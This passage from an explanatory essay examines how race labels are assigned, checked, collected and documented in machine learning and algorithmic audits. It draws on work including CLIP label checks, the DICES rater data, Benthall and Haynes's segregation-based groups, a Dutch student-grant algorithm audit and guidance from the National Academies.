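The new method had the smallest gap in both columns, including the last, where half the labels were changed at random. With two groups, that makes the labels uninformative, yet the method did slightly better than it had with 10% of them changed. Its advantage there can't have come from better use of the labels, and may have come from another part of the training procedure. In another dataset, with 20% of labels changed, a version of the method that made no allowance for wrong labels had a smaller gap than the full version (0.087 compared with 0.105).

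Wu and colleagues used race in one test, detecting manipulated videos of faces labelled White, Black, Asian or other. The largest AUC gap was 0.016 with their method, 0.017 with the best alternative and 0.034 with ordinary training. The difference between the first two is too small to mean much, and the alternative detected manipulated videos better overall.

Using CLIP to check race labels is harder to justify because CLIP can assess only whether a label fits a person's appearance. Leila describes herself as Asian, but CLIP might flag that label as wrong because she doesn't look like most people labelled Asian in its training data. It might accept the label Latina if annotators had chosen that instead. The resulting estimate is closer to the rate of disagreement between two observers than to the share of labels that differ from self-report.

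Wu and colleagues treat CLIP's estimate as confirmed because their method worked best with an assumed error rate of 2%, but the setting that works best need not match the true error rate. They also tested their models on labels that people had corrected. This is a better check on annotation mistakes, but the people who corrected the labels were also observers, so it doesn't show how the people in the videos would describe themselves.

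### Describing race in words

A developer can also write race labels into the text used to train a model. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained encoders to match X-rays with radiologists' reports, they added a sentence giving the patient's race, sex and age band to some sets of reports and removed demographic words from others. The median racial gap in false positives was 10.2 points with the added sentence and 9.2 points with the demographic words removed.

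A developer using a chatbot dataset such as DICES might give a language model a rater's self-reported race and have it predict whether that person would call a reply unsafe. Even a large difference between groups may not make predictions about individuals much more accurate. Suppose half the raters are Black and half are White, and 60% of the Black raters and 40% of the White raters call a reply unsafe. Knowing a rater's race then raises the accuracy of the best possible guess from 50% to 60%.

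If 80% of one group and 60% of the other answered "unsafe", knowing a rater's race wouldn't improve a guess about that rater's answer. "Unsafe" would be the better guess for both groups, and it would be right 70% of the time with or without the label. The label could still help a developer predict the share of each group that would object, which is a more reasonable use than predicting one person's answer.

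A detailed demographic description of a rater can also seem more informative than it is. Two genders, three age bands, three levels of education and five racial groups make 90 possible descriptions. In a dataset with 123 raters, many of these would fit only one person. A model trained on some of that person's answers could use the description to identify them and predict the rest from their own habits, without learning anything about race. To find out whether race helps, the developer has to test the model on raters whose answers were not in the training data, and compare the results with and without the race label.

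## Whether to collect race, and what to record with it

Testing a model by race requires race labels for at least some people, but many companies that build models don't have them. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, most of whom worked on algorithmic fairness or on policies about personal data. Almost all called the lack of demographic data a significant barrier. A product manager at a social media company said that people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team assessed a product. The interviewees' companies usually had customers' age and gender, but few interviewees could use data on race unless they worked in hiring, healthcare or some parts of finance.

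Most of the interviewees worked in the United States for technology companies, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. The interviews are more useful for explaining why companies don't ask about race. Privacy law restricts race data in some places, and lawyers worry that a company will be easier to sue if it finds a disparity and has no plan to fix it. Some practitioners also expected customers to be suspicious of the question.

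### The case for collecting

Supporters of collection argue that nobody can reliably find or fix a disparity without knowing who belongs to which group. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of Covid in the United States, where the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local authorities often left it out. These gaps hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved. Similarly, companies often don't learn that a model discriminates until they have released it and someone complains.

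One of the healthcare practitioners described how group labels can help. A model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the problem was a lack of information about sepsis in Spanish, which they could fix without changing the model. The label here was language, but the same argument applies to keeping race labels.

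The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) also supports collecting race, because researchers need it to study health inequities and recruit a representative range of people. It tells researchers to weigh the harm having the data could cause against the harm of not having it.

### The case against

Andrus and Villeneuve accept that race data can help prove unfair treatment, but argue that collecting it can also hurt the people it is meant to help. One danger is that an organisation will later use the data for something else. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a model trained partly on demographic data, to assess federal prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. The next year, prison officials began using it to help decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic.

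Another danger of collecting race is surveillance. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that organisations have often justified intrusive data collection in poor and marginalised communities by promising better services, so people there have reason to distrust new requests. People can also become much less willing to share data after a breach of trust. Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr disclosed their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

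Other critics object to the categories themselves. Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that racial categories are ranks in an unequal society, not neutral descriptions of people. Developers who ignore race may build models that reproduce this inequality, but using the categories, even to reduce inequality, helps make them seem natural and permanent. Andrus and Villeneuve add that comparing groups can lead people to blame a disadvantaged group for its own results instead of asking how others treat it.

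The arguments about misuse and privacy are stronger against storing every customer's race indefinitely than against asking a sample of volunteers, letting only a separate team see the answers, and deleting them after the test. Misuse is also possible when a company doesn't ask about race. Facebook had never asked users their race, but Benthall and Haynes describe how it let advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from their activity on the site. ProPublica found that advertisers could use this to exclude racial groups from seeing housing adverts.

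Such safeguards don't answer the objection that using racial categories reinforces them. But leaving race out of a dataset doesn't stop landlords or police officers from acting on it, and it makes the effects harder to measure. Andrus and colleagues want companies to decide first what they will do about any disparity they find, and to give the people described a say in how the data is used. They don't recommend simply making collection easier.

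### Alternatives to asking everyone

Bogen's guide for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, compares ways to look for disparities when race data is incomplete, each of which has a different weakness.

| Approach | What the tester needs | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people | Answers from enough people | How the model treats people who refuse |
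| Observe or infer race | Photographs, or names and addresses | How people identify |
| Use a related fact, such as postcode | That fact for each person | Differences between people in the same area |
| Link to another dataset | Race labels and a way to match people | People who don't match |
| Search for badly served groups | The model's results and other facts about people | Which racial groups are affected |
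| Interview users | People willing to talk | How common a problem is |

Bogen argues that a lack of race data doesn't excuse failing to test a model or justify collecting the data carelessly. Bogen's guide recommends using methods that avoid storing a race label for identifiable people where possible, and combining safeguards such as encryption and limits on how long data is kept.

### Replacing race with patterns of segregation

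Benthall and Haynes suggest a way to avoid racial categories. They argue that segregation sustains racial inequality, so a computer could find traits along which people are spatially segregated and group people by those traits. A developer would then check that a model treats these groups fairly.

The method starts with a list of yes-or-no facts about each person, covering physical appearance, social class and national origin. The developer adds up these facts for each neighbourhood and adjusts for its size. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of traits that varies most between neighbourhoods. Each person's score is

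score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is 1 if the person has the trait and 0 otherwise, and each w is the weight for that trait. People who score above a threshold form one group. A second version uses pairs of connected people in a social network instead of neighbourhoods.

Suppose a city has four neighbourhoods of equal size, and the data covers only two traits.

| Neighbourhood | Residents with darker skin | Residents with low incomes |
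|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 70% |
| East | 70% | 60% |
| South | 20% | 30% |
| West | 10% | 20% |

The weights are about 0.83 for darker skin and 0.56 for low income, so someone with both traits scores 1.39. A threshold of 0.7 puts everyone with darker skin in the group, while a threshold of 1 includes only those who also have low incomes. With the higher threshold, an auditor could miss a lender that mistreats well-off Black applicants. Benthall and Haynes don't explain how to choose the threshold.

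The method also needs a great deal of personal data. A company that has avoided asking about race would have to collect information about people's appearance, class and origins, along with their addresses or social connections. Many customers would probably find this more intrusive than a question about race.

It could also miss small groups that live throughout a city. If the few Iranians in Leila's city are spread across many neighbourhoods, their presence will hardly affect how the neighbourhoods differ, even if employers discriminate against them. Hanna and colleagues agree with much of Benthall and Haynes's criticism of racial statistics but call replacing race with the new groups a grave error. They argue that groups based on housing may be of little use for studying courts or schools, and that people would interpret the new groups as races anyway.

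Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the method when they proposed it. They suggest checking whether its groups match people's race labels, so someone would still have to collect those labels. If the groups don't match, they say, the method might have failed to address racial inequality, or it might have found an unrecognised form of discrimination. To tell which, a researcher would need evidence of how people in the new groups are treated.

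### A Dutch audit without individual labels

A Dutch audit tested a related idea, searching for groups that an algorithm treats differently. From 2012 to 2023 the government agency that pays student grants used an algorithm to decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The algorithm gave students risk scores based on their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe.

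*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether software could have pointed to the problem without data on students' origins. The software began with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly split the cluster in which risk classifications varied most. It produced three clusters from the 2014 data. The researchers then used official statistics to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background.

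| Cluster | Students | Classified as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk students also had the largest share with a non-European background, so an auditor who investigated it would have been examining the right group. But the software was likely to find a high-risk cluster because it formed the clusters from the same three facts that the algorithm used to calculate risk. The link to migration background was more informative, and the researchers needed official data on origins to see it.

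The clusters are also a poor substitute for labels. The estimates imply that cluster 3 contained only about 35% of the students with a non-European background, while cluster 2 contained about half. Holstege and colleagues accept that the method can't establish discrimination and present it as a starting point for human investigation. The method can help an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor still needs some data on race or origin to find out who is affected.

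### What to record with each label

Benthall and Haynes want to replace racial categories, but they also ask developers to record who assigned each race label, when, and in what circumstances. People who support collecting race should want the same information, because it helps them find errors. A full record would contain seven items.

| Item | Example of an error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact question and options | A clinic has no multiracial patients because its form allows only one choice |
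| Who answered | A clerk guessed a label that the documentation calls self-reported |
| Date of the answer | A group seems to grow because the form changed |
| All answers before merging | A dataset counts Black Hispanic patients only as Hispanic |
| Coding rules | Someone who ticked only White becomes multiracial because of a written answer |
| Reason for a blank | Patients whom staff never asked look the same as patients who refused |
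| Second measure for some people | Labels look complete but often differ from what people say |

Every row should include the source and date of the race label, because one column can mix patients' answers with clerks' guesses. The source matters most where observers often misclassify a group. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports that relying on observers' labels has led researchers to underestimate infant deaths and cancer among Native Americans.

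People can also leave the race question blank for several reasons. Smith and colleagues suggest that some skip it because they don't think any of the categories describes them. If so, reminders may not help, but adding a category might.

The second measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. Asking the same question again tests the label's reliability. For labels that annotators assign, such as those on photographs, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) also separates lasting disagreements between annotators from changes in one annotator's answers from day to day. Researchers can't tell these apart if the dataset keeps only the majority label.

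Recording observed race alongside self-reported race helps researchers study discrimination. The two can differ a great deal. The same review of health research cites a Latin American project in which interviewers' classifications matched respondents' own in only 61% of cases, and a Brazilian survey in which 75% matched.

### Documentation before and after

ProPublica described the race labels in its COMPAS data only briefly, saying that they came from the sheriff's office, listing the categories, and noting that 343 cases were marked "Other". Many datasets come with less information, but readers still can't tell whether officers asked defendants their race. ProPublica's journalists didn't know, but saying so would have warned later researchers not to call the labels self-reported.

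A hospital can describe its own records better. Suppose it releases data on 10,000 patients with the description "Race: self-reported (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Other)". An improved description might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Item | Improved documentation |
|---|---|
| Question | "What is your race? Choose one." Five options, with space to write under Other |
| Who answered | Patient: 6,200. Relative: 900. Clerk, without asking: 1,400. No label: 1,500. Each row gives the source |
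| Date | Each row gives the date, from 2021 to 2025. The form did not change |
| Original answers | A separate column contains all 240 written answers, 35 of which name more than one race |
| Coding rules | Staff moved written answers into a listed category where possible, and coded "Iranian" as White |
| Blanks | Staff did not ask: 900. Patient refused: 350. Patient was unable to answer: 250 |
| Second measure | In 2026, 300 randomly chosen patients with labels answered the question again. Their answers matched 209 of 220 labels from patients, 27 of 30 from relatives and 38 of 50 from clerks |

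The original description was wrong for more than a quarter of the 8,500 labels, since patients supplied only 6,200 of them. In the second measure, about 5% of patients who had chosen their own label gave an answer that differed from it, compared with 24% of those whose label a clerk had guessed. The 24% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 50 people, but the true rate is probably between 14% and 37%, well above 5%.

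Leila's row would now show that a clerk entered White without asking her. An analyst could repeat a comparison using only labels that came from patients and see whether the result changed. The coding rules would also show that Leila could have been coded as White even if she had written "Iranian" herself.

### Published guidance and how well researchers follow it

The most detailed guidance concerns genetics. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) tells researchers not to use race as a substitute for genetic variation, even when it is self-reported. It also asks them to explain how they chose and assigned group labels, why they grouped people as they did, and, if they relabel old samples, how the new labels relate to the old ones.

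The committee also says researchers should apply each kind of label to everyone in a study, instead of describing some people by race and others by nationality. MIMIC's hospital categories, which include both Black and Portuguese, would not meet this requirement. The committee did not propose a standard list of groups, because the right description depends on the research question.

The 2025 report extends the discussion to biomedical research in general and recommends that researchers reconsider their use of race at every stage of a study and explain their decisions when they publish. According to the National Academies' *New Report Calls for Changes to How Biomedical Research Uses Race*, surveys should let people choose several categories, and researchers should report multiracial people's answers in as much detail as possible. The report also advises against relying only on the categories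 people tick, according to The Pathologist's *Time to Rethink Race-based Research?*

The Journal of the American Medical Association asks authors to name specific groups instead of using collective terms, and to write "race and ethnicity" instead of "race/ethnicity". These terms are clearer, but readers also need to know where each label came from.

A 2011 review, described in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, found that many studies didn't define their racial terms or justify recording race. Some used different terms in the main article and its supplement. Smith and colleagues later reviewed population health studies and found similar problems, though their summary gives no percentage. The National Academies acknowledged in 2023 that earlier guidance had made little difference in genetics.

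This is good evidence that publishing advice isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether the newer rules work. To find out, researchers could compare papers from before and after a journal adopted its rules and count how many state who supplied the race labels. Journals could also require that information before accepting a paper, which the National Academies' call for submission guidelines would allow.

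### The costs of better labels

Asking more questions takes people's time and may lead some to refuse. One practitioner in Andrus and colleagues' study said US financial companies got very few replies to optional questions about race, so the companies used the answers only to check inferred labels. When a social media company asked users whether they would share more demographic information, most said no because they feared it would affect what they saw.

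A company can reduce the burden by asking only a random sample of people the second question. If 5% of people give a different answer, a sample of 400 will usually estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points. But the company would have to ask a larger share of the people in small groups, who may have more reason to worry about how it will use their answers.

Some practitioners thought companies could earn more trust by explaining why they want data on race and reporting what they find. One consultant suggested that outside auditors require companies to make enforceable public promises to use the data only for testing. Such a promise would address misuse better than a general privacy policy, if someone checks that the company keeps it.

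Detailed records also make people easier to identify. Five facts with four possible answers each create 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people would have fewer than ten people per combination on average. Some combinations would describe only one person, who might be identifiable even with their name removed. People who write an unusual answer about race are more likely to be identifiable in this way.

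In the Dutch audit, the national statistics office rounded group sizes to the nearest ten and didn't publish results for groups of fewer than ten people. This protects privacy but can hide how an algorithm treats the smallest groups. A hospital could publish broad categories and let approved researchers analyse the original answers on a secure computer. Outsiders would find it harder to check the results, but the hospital could keep the original answers, which show how it made the categories.
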